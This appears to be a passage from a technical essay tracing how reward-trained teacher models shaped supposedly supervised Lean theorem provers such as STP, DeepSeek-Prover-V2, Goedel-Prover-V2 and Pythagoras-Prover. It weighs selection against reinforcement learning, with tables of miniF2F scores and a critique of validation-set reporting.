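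The limit does not apply when developers remove the penalty altogether, as many now do. With β exactly zero, every distribution over accepted proofs receives the full reward, including one that always gives the same proof, so nothing in the objective preserves the variety of the starting model's proofs.

### How much each theorem counts

With more than one theorem, the methods can also differ in how they divide their effort among the theorems. For an easy theorem with p = 0.5 and a hard one with p = 0.02, the table shows the weight each method gives to a small increase in the theorem's success rate.

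| Method | Weight | Easy theorem | Hard theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, or supervised training on every accepted proof | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 2 | 7.1 |
| Supervised training with equal total weight per solved theorem | 1/p | 2 | 50 |

If developers keep every accepted proof, easy theorems contribute more examples, which exactly cancels the factor 1/p, so the result matches the policy gradient. Lin and colleagues kept one proof per statement for Goedel-Prover, and Dong and Ma weighted each proof by the reciprocal of the number of proofs accepted for its statement. Both choices favor hard theorems, as in the last row.

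These weights apply only when the model finds at least one proof. At p = 0.02, all 32 attempts fail about 52% of the time, and the theorem then contributes nothing in that round under any of these methods.

The weighting doesn't settle whether selection is reinforcement learning, because GRPO and the plain policy gradient also differ in how they weight theorems.

### Reward or conditioning

Researchers who build provers usually class selection as reinforcement learning. Dong and Ma use "RL" and "expert iteration" almost interchangeably, and *Bourbaki* (2025), a paper on another prover, calls expert iteration a common way to do reinforcement learning for theorem proving. The gradient result supports this classification better than usage does, because training on accepted proofs initially moves the model in exactly the direction that raises the reward.

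Alternatively, one can see selection as conditioning a predictor on a fact. By Bayes' rule, q is the starting model's distribution over proofs, given that the proof is valid. A model fitted to q learns what the starting model's valid proofs look like. Similarly, few people would say that removing false entries from an encyclopedia before training a language model on it rewards the model for telling the truth.

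The conditioning view works well for a single round of selection. The starting model generates all the proofs before training begins, so the student cannot affect the data. The target q also stays close to the starting model, since no proof is more than 1/p times as probable under q as under the starting model, or 50 times when p = 0.02.

But the reward view is also correct for a single round. If p_θ is the success rate of the model being trained, then

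$$\log p_\theta \geq -\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

At the start, with p = 0.02, the divergence is about 3.9 and the two sides are equal. If training lowers the divergence to 0.69, the model must succeed at least half the time. A model that learns to predict the accepted proofs well therefore also becomes good at producing them. The two views describe the same calculation, and for one round they differ mostly in wording.

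Repeating the rounds increases the difference. In principle, a second round on the same theorem should add nothing, because a model that matches q already writes only valid proofs. Developers repeat the process because training on proofs of easier theorems helps the model prove harder ones, and those new proofs then join the training data. After dozens of rounds, the model is still a predictor, but mainly of its own earlier successful proofs, which may include ones that the starting model would almost never have written.

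Minimo, an earlier system with a conjecturer and a prover, is an extreme case. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes it as learning to prove theorems from scratch. Minimo worked in a much simpler setting than Lean, but it started without a trained model, so its skill can hardly have come from conditioning a predictor of human proofs.

Repeated sampling can also narrow the range of proofs. Suppose one kind of valid proof appears once in 100 attempts. A round of 32 attempts misses it about 72% of the time, and training on the other proofs may then make it even rarer. As updates get smaller and developers take fresh samples after each one, expert iteration approaches the policy gradient, except in how it weights theorems.

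STP also departs from pure conditioning because its loss favors short proofs and proofs that Lean checks quickly. Dong and Ma don't specify units, but if they measure length in tokens and time in seconds, an extra 700 tokens or 70 seconds halves a proof's weight. A longer proof is no less valid, so this weighting reflects a preference among valid proofs.

A defender of the conditioning view could imagine a judge who accepts each proof with a probability that falls with its length, so that training conditions on the judge's approval. But the same construction works for any reward with an upper limit. It would turn almost all reinforcement learning into conditioning, so the mathematical form alone can't distinguish the two.

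STP's other departure is its conjecturer, which trains on statements that the current prover can barely prove. This set changes whenever the prover improves. Dong and Ma call the selection rule a reward, which seems right.

The more useful distinction is whether the training data changes as the model is updated. One round of selection from a fixed model can reasonably count as prediction from a filtered dataset. Many rounds, each sampling from the newly updated model, fit the definition of reward optimization because they change the weights to raise a score on the model's own outputs. The boundary is not sharp, since two rounds may differ little from one, but the safety proposal of Bengio and colleagues draws a similar line by requiring a fixed dataset.

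### One family of methods: the α-DPG experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues treated selection and reinforcement learning as one family of methods and compared its members in Lean. Like Dong and Ma, they started from V1.5-SFT, and they followed the setup of He and colleagues. Their method, α-DPG, always trains the model toward q, the distribution of accepted proofs. The setting α changes how the method measures the model's distance from q.

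At α = 0, the method uses the forward divergence, KL(q‖π), which penalizes a model for giving low probability to any accepted proof. As α approaches 1, it moves toward the reverse divergence, KL(π‖q), which penalizes a model for writing proofs that Lean rejects. Kruszewski and colleagues show that fine-tuning on accepted samples from the starting model minimizes the forward divergence, and that the update is approximately the policy gradient when α is just below 1.

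They illustrate the trade-off with three possible answers, of which the verifier accepts the first and third. The ideal model gives each of those half the time. One model gives all three answers about equally often, so about a third of its answers are wrong. Another gives the first answer 80% of the time and the others 10% each, so it is wrong less often but rarely gives the third. At α = 0, the varied model is closer to the ideal, with a divergence of 0.42 against 0.57. At α = 0.99, the more accurate model is much closer, with a divergence of 10.3 against 34.1.

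The table shows their results on the 200 held-out theorems. The last column gives the Shannon entropy of the lemmas and earlier theorems used in the proofs, which is higher when they are more varied.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1.5-SFT, before training | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
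| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, strong penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |

Raising α from 0 to 0.999 increased the success rate on a single attempt by about 10 percentage points, but the model solved 13 fewer theorems when it had 256 attempts at each. At α = 0.999, the results closely resemble those of GRPO without a penalty. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

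GRPO with a strong penalty ended close to α-DPG at α = 0, as expected if both were approaching the same distribution. Neither came near the 99.8% that the formula gives for a theorem with p = 0.02 and β = 0.1. The formula describes a perfect fit on one training theorem, while these models were trained for 200 steps and tested on theorems outside their training data.

The experiment does not include ordinary fine-tuning on accepted proofs. At α = 0, α-DPG samples from the current model and corrects for its drift by giving extra weight to accepted proofs that the model has become less likely to generate, so training still targets the original q. Standard expert iteration has no such correction, so repeated rounds may move a model from the behavior at α = 0 toward that of the policy gradient. The results also come from one starting model and 200 theorems, and the differences in pass@256 among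 the low values of α are only a few problems.

STP shows no obvious loss of variety on miniF2F. Its lead over V1.5-SFT is 10.8 points at 128 attempts and 11.8 at 25,600, whereas if it had lost variety, its lead would usually shrink as attempts increase. Dong and Ma periodically retrained from the starting weights on all the proofs accepted so far, which may have helped. The new exercises could also have offset some loss of variety.

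### Which conditions STP meets

The final STP model meets Condition 1 because Dong and Ma trained it from V1.5-SFT in one pass over a fixed file of proofs, with no reward in the loss. Earlier STP checkpoints generated most of those proofs, so the final stage is self-distillation. If the 48-round loop that trained those checkpoints counts as reward optimization, they were reward-optimized teachers and STP fails Condition 2. If it does not count, whether STP meets Conditions 2 and 3 depends on the history of DeepSeek-Coder V2. STP fails Condition 4 in either case, because Lean selected the proofs.

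Treating long loops as reward optimization also means that Goedel-Prover would have failed Condition 2 even with V1.5-SFT as its first teacher.

More reinforcement learning improves STP slightly. Kim and Yun trained it with a version of GRPO that scores individual proof steps as well as the whole proof. STP's miniF2F score rose from 55.9% to 57.1% at 32 attempts and from 56.7% to 59.2% at 64. On ProofNet, it gained 1.4 points at 32 attempts and nothing at 64. Lean's feedback on each step contains information that STP's pass-or-fail selection didn't use, so these gains don't show that selection and reinforcement learning differ when they receive the same signal.

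A fairer test of prediction would stop after one round of selection. STP's preparation stage came close to this. Dong and Ma sampled 32 proofs per Lean Workbook statement from V1.5-SFT, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned on them together with Mathlib, but they do not report a miniF2F score for the resulting model. The Isabelle version would need a different test, since Llemma-7b learned only from human-written proofs before its first round. Sampling proofs from Llemma-7b once, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning on them would measure how much a single round of selection adds, without the influence of DeepSeek's earlier expert iteration.

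## DeepSeek-Prover-V2: where its cold-start data came from

STP had no teacher trained with GRPO. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which succeeded the V1.5 models that STP and Goedel-Prover were built on, learned from a teacher that had been trained extensively with reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues also trained both sizes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with GRPO, so neither is a supervised prover or meets even Condition 1. But a supervised stage came before GRPO, and the prover may have acquired some of its skill from its teacher during that stage. Later provers such as Goedel-Prover-V2 learned from DeepSeek-Prover-V2's outputs, so they could have acquired some of the same skill indirectly.

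### From a hard theorem to a training example

Ren and colleagues began with expert iteration on short proofs, which contain only Lean code, with no reasoning trace. In each round, the current prover tried the problems that earlier versions had not solved. Short proofs take little compute to sample. On miniF2F, the finished 7-billion-parameter model writes about 440 tokens per answer when it gives only the code and about 4,500 when it reasons first.

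For the harder problems, DeepSeek-V3 worked through each one in words, then wrote a proof sketch in Lean that stated the intermediate steps and left each step's proof as `sorry`. It was asked only for a sketch because general-purpose models struggle to write complete Lean proofs.

One example of this format in the paper is a sketch for a 1992 Olympiad problem, which asks for a proof that if 1 < p < q < r are integers and (p−1)(q−1)(r−1) divides pqr−1, then the three numbers are either 2, 4, 8 or 3, 5, 15. In this case the finished prover wrote the sketch. It opens with `have h₂ : p ≥ 2 := by sorry`, continues with similar lines for q ≥ 3 and r ≥ 4, and ends with the theorem's full conclusion as a single step. Nearly all the work of the proof remains in that last step, so plans in this format can vary in how much they help.

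A 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to prove each step of V3's sketch as a separate theorem, with the earlier steps as assumptions. Once it had proved them all, its proofs could replace the `sorry` marks to give a complete proof of the original theorem.

Splitting a proof this way, with a good plan, can save enough search to bring a theorem within reach of a weak prover. Suppose a hypothetical proof has four steps and the prover gets each one right once in ten attempts. If the steps are independent, the prover would need about 10,000 attempts to get the whole proof right at once, but only about 40 if it searched for each step separately.

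The "hundreds" of cold-start examples all came from theorems that the small prover had proved only in pieces, so every example depended on a plan from V3. The prover might have proved some of these theorems without a plan if it had made more attempts at proving them whole.

Ren and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pre-trained model from which DeepSeek had made V3, on the cold-start examples and the short proofs from expert iteration. Next they trained the model with GRPO, rewarding it mainly for proofs that Lean accepted. The model's proofs often departed from its own plans, so early in this stage they also penalized proofs that left out the planned steps. This penalty encouraged the prover to keep using the approach it had learned from V3's examples.

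### The rewards behind DeepSeek-V3's reasoning

Several DeepSeek models with similar names contributed to the supervised stage.

| Model | How DeepSeek trained it | Contribution to the supervised stage |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pre-training on web pages and e-books | Starting weights |
| R1 series | Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | Reasoning that V3 learned from |
| V3 | V3-Base, then fine-tuning and GRPO | Reasoning traces and proof sketches |
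| 7B prover | Expert iteration in Lean | Proofs of the steps |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) confirms that V3 learned from a reinforcement-trained model. It explains where V3's reasoning examples came from: "we generate the data by leveraging an internal DeepSeek-R1 model". R1 is DeepSeek's reasoning model, which learned through reinforcement learning to write long solutions and check its own work.

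DeepSeek found R1's answers accurate but often too long and badly formatted, so it built a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or code, to generate training data for V3. Each expert learned from ordinary answers and from R1's answers, then went through reinforcement learning until it combined R1's reflection and checking with a tidier style. DeepSeek sampled answers from the experts, fine-tuned V3-Base on the good ones, and then trained the resulting model with GRPO. The GRPO rewards came partly from fixed rules, such as whether a final answer was correct or a program passed its tests, and partly from a learned reward model.

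V3's reasoning traces therefore fail Condition 2 several times over, and removing V3's own GRPO stage would not change that.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* measures the effect of the R1 data on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, by comparing a version trained on short reasoning with one trained on answers from the experts. The expert data raised the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 74.6% to 83.2%, and a coding score from 31.1% to 37.4%. Answers to the mathematics problems also grew from an average of 769 tokens to 1,510, so part of the gain may come from longer reasoning. The result can't be carried over exactly to V3, but it shows that reasoning from R1 can substantially improve a student trained only to predict it.

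Reinforcement learning had also improved R1 far more than it had improved DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the teacher in the Goedel-Prover case. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from V3-Base, without supervised examples. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 had gained only 1.8 points on miniF2F from its GRPO stage. V3 scored 39.2% on the same AIME, between R1-Zero's starting and final scores, but the comparison is rough because V3 had a shorter limit on answers.

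R1 and V3 were rewarded for correct answers, but the prover's task is to write proofs. The mathematics problems used in R1's reinforcement learning all had answers that a program could compare with a reference, and DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness was hard to check. V3's rule-based rewards worked similarly. DeepSeek's accounts of the two models don't describe a reward for Lean proofs. The skills V3 could pass on from its reward training were probably general mathematical ones, such as choosing useful intermediate steps, separating cases and noticing mistakes. Skill in writing Lean had to come mostly from the 7B prover and expert iteration.

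V3's general reasoning skill may still have contributed a great deal. Ren and colleagues tested an updated V3 on 15 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and it answered eight correctly by majority vote over 16 attempts. The finished prover, which was given the answers and had to prove them in Lean, succeeded on six. Finding an answer and proving it are different tasks, but V3 could evidently reason about many problems of the difficulty that the finished prover handled.

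The finished prover's style also slightly resembles R1-Zero's. In its solution to the 1992 Olympiad problem, the prover writes "Wait, no" and restarts the calculation. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a sudden rise in the word "wait" while R1-Zero was learning to reflect on its answers. The habit could have passed from an R1 model to V3 and then to the prover, but the prover's own GRPO stage or ordinary web text could also have produced it.

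DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to help train V3, and used V3 to help train the released R1. V3 rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a more readable style, and DeepSeek trained the released R1 on the rewritten text before reinforcement learning. The internal model used to train V3 must therefore have been an earlier one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* does not identify its version or starting weights.

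DeepSeek trained both V3 and the large prover from the same weights, V3-Base, which suggests a fairly clean control. Researchers could prompt V3-Base with a few example sketches, have it write the plans in place of V3, and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged. If the resulting prover were almost as good, V3's later training, including its reinforcement learning, would have added little to the supervised stage. Ren and colleagues report no such experiment.

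### The 7B prover and its proofs

Whether the small prover had been trained with rewards is harder to establish, because Ren and colleagues do not name its starting weights. They say only that its training largely followed the procedure of their earlier provers. If it began from V1.5-RL rather than V1.5-Base, which had no reward training, it had already been through the GRPO stage in which Xin and colleagues used Lean's verdicts as the reward. Ren and colleagues say they started the 7B model they later released from V1.5-Base, so that is a plausible guess for the small prover too.

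Either way, the prover then went through repeated rounds of sampling and selection, and many such rounds fit the definition of reward optimization. The reward here was for proofs in Lean, unlike the rewards behind V3's reasoning. Each cold-start example therefore combined a plan from a model rewarded for correct answers with proofs from a model selected for writing valid Lean.

V3 also affected the short proofs, although it wrote none of them. Ren and colleagues turned each step of V3's sketches into two new training theorems, one with the earlier steps as assumptions and one without. These were easier than the original problems, so the prover could learn from them before it could prove the full theorem. Removing the few hundred cold-start examples would leave part of V3's influence in place, because these training theorems also came from its sketches.

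The supervised data also drew on other provers. Ren and colleagues added problems from the Lean Workbook and from work by Lin and colleagues and by Dong and Ma. They say they also used STP's public dataset in supervised fine-tuning, but not whether they kept its proofs or only its statements. If they kept the proofs, the training text also included output from STP's long self-play loop.

### Model-written text in the starting weights

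Ren and colleagues started from V3-Base, which had no reward stage of its own, so they didn't inherit V3's fine-tuning and GRPO through the weights. But a pre-trained model can still learn from reward-optimized models if their answers appear in the web pages in its training data.

DeepSeek acknowledges this possibility in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). According to the supplement, DeepSeek trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text, but some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly. The training data also included a good deal of worked reasoning in mathematics and code, which DeepSeek credits with helping the model produce plausible solutions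 that reinforcement learning could build on.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek told referees of its R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek accepted, however, that R1's base model would have taken in whatever AI-generated text was already on the web. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* repeats DeepSeek's account of the pre-training data. Neither source independently confirms that account, because DeepSeek did not publish the data with the paper.

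OpenAI trains its chat models partly with reinforcement learning, so on a strict reading V3-Base fails Condition 3, as would almost any model pre-trained on an unfiltered copy of the recent web. It seems more useful to ask how much text from such models V3-Base saw and what it could learn from it. DeepSeek doesn't report the number of these pages or their share of V3-Base's 14.8 trillion training tokens. A model also learns much less directly from an answer copied onto a web page than from a reasoning trace that DeepSeek selected for fine-tuning.

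Even a modest amount of text from OpenAI's models could matter if it improved the model's guesses before reinforcement learning. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that reinforcement learning can take a correct answer from among a model's 15 most likely guesses and make it the most likely one. If OpenAI's answers helped put the correct guess among those 15, some of the improvement that DeepSeek credits to its own reinforcement learning would depend on OpenAI's earlier reward training. A purely supervised prover built on V3-Base would have the same advantage, so the effect would be present on both sides of a comparison between provers that start from these weights.

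A cleaner test would need a base model whose training text predates the wide use of chat models, or one whose developers had filtered out text written by such models. The first would probably be a weaker prover for unrelated reasons, since newer models also benefit from more data and better training methods.

### The smaller release

Ren and colleagues built the released 7B model from V1.5-Base, after extending its context length from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. The fine-tuning data included the large prover's outputs from GRPO, along with short proofs from expert iteration so that the model could also answer without a reasoning trace.

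Between this fine-tuning and its own GRPO stage, the 7B model was a supervised prover. It met Condition 1 but clearly failed Condition 2, because nearly all its new skill came from a teacher partway through reward training. A score from this stage would have shown how well prediction alone can transfer such a teacher's skill, but the paper does not report one.

The finished 7B model solved 75.6% of the miniF2F test set with 32 attempts per problem. Goedel-Prover, which is the same size and also began from V1.5-Base, had solved 57.6%. The difference is 18 points, or about 44 problems, though the two models were tested on slightly different versions of the set.

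Longer reasoning explains only part of this. When the new model writes Lean code without a reasoning trace, as Goedel-Prover does, it still solves 68.0%. The remaining lead of about ten points could come from the large teacher, the model's own GRPO stage or better training problems, and the published scores don't separate these effects. Judging by the gains of one to three points that other groups found with similar 7B provers, GRPO on the small model alone probably did not produce most of the lead. That would leave a large role for the teacher and the data, but the new model had learned much longer reasoning than those earlier provers, so GRPO may have helped it more.

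### The 90.2% and 91.0% on the validation set

Ren and colleagues report that V3 and the 7B prover together solved 220 of the 244 miniF2F validation problems (90.2%), while the finished 671B model solved 222 (91.0%). They describe the combined system as nearly matching the finished prover. At first sight, the supervised stage and GRPO seem to have added less than one percentage point to what V3 and the 7B prover could already do.

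But the finished model's score includes the 220 problems already solved during expert iteration, as the small prover improved and V3 supplied plans for the problems it had missed. Ren and colleagues ran the finished model only on the remaining 24 problems, with 8,192 attempts at each. It solved two, which they added to the earlier total. This method guaranteed the finished model a score of at least 90.2%, even if it could not solve many of the original 220 by itself.

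The search budgets also differed, and no one can correct for the difference because the paper gives no total for the attempts behind the first 220 solved problems. The finished model made almost 200,000 attempts at the last 24. A problem counted as solved if any version of the small prover had proved it in any round, either whole or in pieces. This generous standard left the finished model with only the 24 hardest problems, ten of which came from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

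Both systems had also trained on this set. Ren and colleagues deliberately used the validation problems in their curriculum and split the difficult ones into steps for the small prover to practice on. Accepted proofs went into the data for the next round, and from there into the supervised data for the large model. A score on these problems partly measures how thoroughly the pipeline worked on them, and is much weaker evidence of how well the model would prove new theorems.

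With enough search, V3's plans, a small prover and Lean produced proofs for 90.2% of the validation set. Because V3 was already reward-trained, this is little evidence for what prediction can do without reward, but it does show that much of the material needed for a strong prover was available before the final GRPO stage. Measuring how much the large model added would require running V3 and the 7B prover on the test problems with a fixed number of attempts. Ren and colleagues kept the test set for the finished models and report no such run.

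### Test scores and the missing checkpoint

The table gives the published miniF2F test scores for the finished models. Some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs later turned out to be invalid because of a bug in Lean, but that is unrelated to where its cold-start data came from.

| Attempts per problem | 671B with reasoning | 671B without reasoning | 7B with reasoning | 7B without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
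| 1 | 61.9% | 59.5% | 58.6% | 55.5% |
| 32 | 82.4% | 73.8% | 75.6% | 68.0% |
| 1,024 | 86.6% | 76.7% | 79.9% | 73.2% |
| 8,192 | 88.9% | 78.3% | 82.0% | 75.0% |

The large model gains little from reasoning when it has one attempt, but at 8,192 attempts it solves 26 more problems with reasoning than without. This difference doesn't isolate V3's contribution, even though V3's examples introduced the reasoning, because the same GRPO-trained weights produced both sets of results and answers with reasoning are about nine times as long. Ren and colleagues also found that the large model often puts short comments in its Lean code even when not asked to reason, so its results without reasoning are a poor substitute for those of a model that never saw V3's traces.

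The most helpful score would be that of the 671B model after supervised fine-tuning and before GRPO, when it was a supervised prover that met Condition 1 but not Condition 2. Ren and colleagues report no benchmark scores for the model at this stage. They say reinforcement learning from the cold start significantly improved the model's theorem proving, but the published results do not show by how much.

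The published score of 82.4% doesn't show how much GRPO added to this checkpoint. If the checkpoint already solved 80% of the test set at 32 attempts, GRPO added only about two points, and imitation of a reward-trained teacher accounts for nearly all of the final result. If it solved 60%, GRPO added more than 20 points, and the prover is strong evidence that imitating such a teacher was not enough.

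Results from other models can't settle the question either. GRPO did little for DeepSeek's earlier 7B prover but a great deal for R1-Zero, which started from the same V3-Base weights as the large prover. Supervised training on V3's traces may already have given the large prover some of the gain that GRPO gave R1-Zero. But there were only a few hundred traces, so this training may mainly have taught the model a format that GRPO then made effective.

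Since the supervised model could already solve the GRPO problems some of the time, GRPO probably began by making existing successes more reliable, as He and colleagues found with V1.5-SFT. It could also have added new abilities, because practice on solvable theorems can help a model prove theorems it had never solved. Scores for the supervised checkpoint at both 32 and 8,192 attempts would have helped to distinguish these effects. If its deficit relative to the GRPO-trained model had mostly disappeared with more attempts, GRPO would have mainly reduced the number of attempts needed to find a proof.

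The gap also affects later comparisons. For Goedel-Prover, subtracting V1.5-SFT's score from V1.5-RL's gave a rough estimate of how much the teacher had gained from GRPO. This can't be done for a student of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and even a score for the missing checkpoint would not account for the rewards used to train V3's reasoning.

Compute can hardly have been the obstacle, since 32 attempts at each of the 244 test problems come to 7,808, slightly fewer than Ren and colleagues sampled in a single step of GRPO.

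## Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras-Prover: two later generations of students

Goedel-Prover-V2, released in August 2025, learned from DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs, and Pythagoras-Prover, released in June 2026, learned from Goedel-Prover-V2's. Each finished student scored higher than its teacher on miniF2F, but the developers also trained both students with GRPO, so neither finished model is a supervised prover. Pythagoras-Prover also has published scores from before GRPO, and its larger version already scored higher than DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at that stage.

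### How Goedel-Prover-V2 learned from DeepSeek's provers

*Goedel-Prover-V2* uses three supervised training sets. The 7B and 671B versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 generated the first by attempting to prove Lean statements on a large scale. The team used it to fine-tune two of Alibaba's general-purpose models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

The second set added examples of repair, in which a prover reads its failed proof with Lean's error messages and writes a corrected version. The newly fine-tuned students wrote some of these examples and the 671B teacher wrote others, using 144 H100 processors. The paper does not give the share of examples each model wrote.

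For the third set, the student worked on problems made to fit its level. When it failed to prove a theorem, the team used Lean's `extract_goal` command to turn the unproved steps of the attempt into new theorems. A step in a failed proof may be false, so the team added its negation as well. Qwen3-32B also wrote easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. By this stage the student was producing its own training data, but it had learned to write proofs from DeepSeek's models.

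The last training stage was GRPO, with about 46,000 inputs for the smaller model and 65,000 for the larger. Half of the inputs were theorems to prove and half were failed proofs to repair. The team dropped the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point and skipped problems that the model never solved or solved more than three quarters of the time.

The table compares the finished students with their teachers, without the repair mode.

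| Model | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 8,192 attempts | PutnamBench, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.6% | 82.0% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 82.4% | 88.9% | 22 problems |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 84.6% | 90.2% | not reported |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 92.2% | 43 problems |

Two rounds of repair raise the students' scores at 32 attempts to 86.7% and 90.4%.

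### What reinforcement learning and averaging added

From the second training set onward, the team averaged the weights after each stage with those of an earlier model. If θ₀ are the earlier weights and θ the newly trained ones, the averaged model has weights

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta.$$

The team did this because, late in training, its models' success rate rose with one attempt per problem but fell with 32, a sign that their proofs had become less varied.

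To study GRPO and averaging together, the team took checkpoints after 60, 80 and 90 steps of GRPO and mixed each with earlier weights in several proportions. More GRPO kept raising success at the first attempt. With 32 attempts, the score for whole proofs leveled off, while the score with repair kept improving. Adding more of the earlier weights lowered success at the first attempt, but a mixture scored highest at 32 attempts. He et al. found that GRPO mostly reinforces proofs that are already common, so the earlier weights may have restored some of the rarer ones.

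These trends don't show how much GRPO added overall, because the checkpoints had all been through at least 60 steps and the paper reports no score for the supervised model that GRPO started from. That model is the one that would count as a supervised prover, and its equivalent for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has no published result either. The paper also defines α in two opposite ways, so the mixtures it tested, with α from 0.6 to 0.9, could be mostly the newly trained model or mostly the earlier one.

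GRPO improved repair more than whole-proof writing, and the team thinks this is because good repair examples were scarce. DeepSeek's models had supplied plenty of whole proofs, and for these GRPO mainly made success more reliable. Supervised examples and GRPO therefore seem to supply some of the same skill, so that a student with enough good examples gains less from reward. The experiment doesn't address whether a reward-trained model has to write those examples.

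### A student that beats its teacher

With 32 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solves about five more miniF2F problems than the 671B teacher, which is about 80 times its size. The 32B student solves about 14 more than the teacher. Both students could still owe their skill to the teacher, even though they outperform it.

But the first training set contained accepted proofs from a large search, so the teacher's score at 32 attempts understates what the student learned from. With 8,192 attempts, the 671B model solves 88.9% of miniF2F, slightly more than the 32B student solves with 32. Up to about that level, the student may have learned to find proofs in a few attempts that its teacher found only in thousands.

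Compressed search can't be the whole explanation, because with 8,192 attempts of its own the 32B student solves about eight more problems than the teacher. The extra skill could have come from the training problems made for its level, from its own GRPO stage or from Qwen3's earlier training.

The student's 5.7-point lead over its teacher also doesn't measure the confound, because the lead would be the same however much the teacher's reinforcement learning contributed to the student's score of 88.1%. To measure the confound, we would need a second student, trained in the same way on proofs from a teacher that had never been trained with reward. A score of 87% for the second student would mean that the first teacher's reinforcement learning mattered little, while a score of 75% would mean that it mattered a great deal.

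The result shows that a student can outscore its teacher. It is weaker evidence on whether a developer who only imitates needs a better teacher to improve, because Goedel-Prover-V2 also had reward training. The first Goedel-Prover's supervised model, which beat V1.5-RL on miniF2F but not on ProofNet, is better evidence on that question.

### Pythagoras-Prover's supervised stage

Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out in *Pythagoras-Prover* to build a strong prover that a group with limited computing power could train. They took problems from public mathematics datasets, translated them into Lean with the Goedel team's translation model, and had Goedel-Prover-V2-32B make two attempts at each. They kept a statement if Lean accepted either proof.

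This first pass yielded 239,824 proofs from 852,641 statements, or 28%. To use some of the failures, Leang and colleagues sorted Lean's error messages into seven types and had two Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, write simpler problems that isolated the step that had gone wrong. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 79% of those. A newer Qwen model also wrote variants of competition problems, which yielded another 338,683 proofs. The full corpus contained about 840,000 verified proofs.

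Leang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B on the corpus in order of difficulty. They saved computing power by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model, and by limiting examples to 8,192 tokens. If a reasoning trace and its proof together exceeded the limit, they kept only the proof.

| Stage | 4B, miniF2F pass@32 | 32B, miniF2F pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
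| Supervised training only | 79.10% | 84.02% |
| After GRPO | not reported | not reported |
| After GRPO and self-distillation | 86.07% | 89.75% |

The supervised scores may be off by a point or two. A separate test of the rule for long traces reports 79.10% and 80.70% for the 4B model, and 83.20% and 84.02% for the 32B. The test's row labels contradict its stated gains, so it is unclear which score in each pair belongs to the recipe that Leang and colleagues adopted.

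The supervised 32B Pythagoras-Prover solved 84.02% of miniF2F, more than the 82.4% solved by the GRPO-trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is about 20 times larger. Pythagoras-Prover's lineage makes this a much less clear win for prediction over reward than the scores alone would indicate. Its training proofs came from Goedel-Prover-V2-32B after that model's GRPO stage. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B had learned from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 after its GRPO stage, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2's cold-start plans came from DeepSeek-V3, which was also trained with reward. Pythagoras-Prover meets Condition 1 but fails Condition 2 at every one of these steps.

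The student compares less favorably with its own teacher, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. Both models began from Qwen3-32B, so they have the same size and starting weights, but the student solved about ten fewer problems. The gap may reflect skill that imitation failed to transfer, but the student's training also used less compute. On PutnamBench, the teacher's first attempts averaged about 18,400 tokens, more than twice the length limit on the student's training examples. On the hardest problems, the student therefore probably saw many finished proofs without the reasoning behind them.

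### Why GRPO added so little

Leang and colleagues next trained both models with GRPO, sampling eight attempts per problem and keeping only problems that the model solved between one and five times. They report "only modest gains" over the supervised models, which they attribute to their corpus. They argue that the models had already learned to search for proofs well and had little left to gain, because Lean had verified every example and the examples came in order of difficulty.

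Much of the corpus's content depended on the teacher, though, because Lean can verify a proof only after a prover has found it. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B had already been trained by GRPO with the same kind of reward, so its students may have received much of the benefit of GRPO before their own began.

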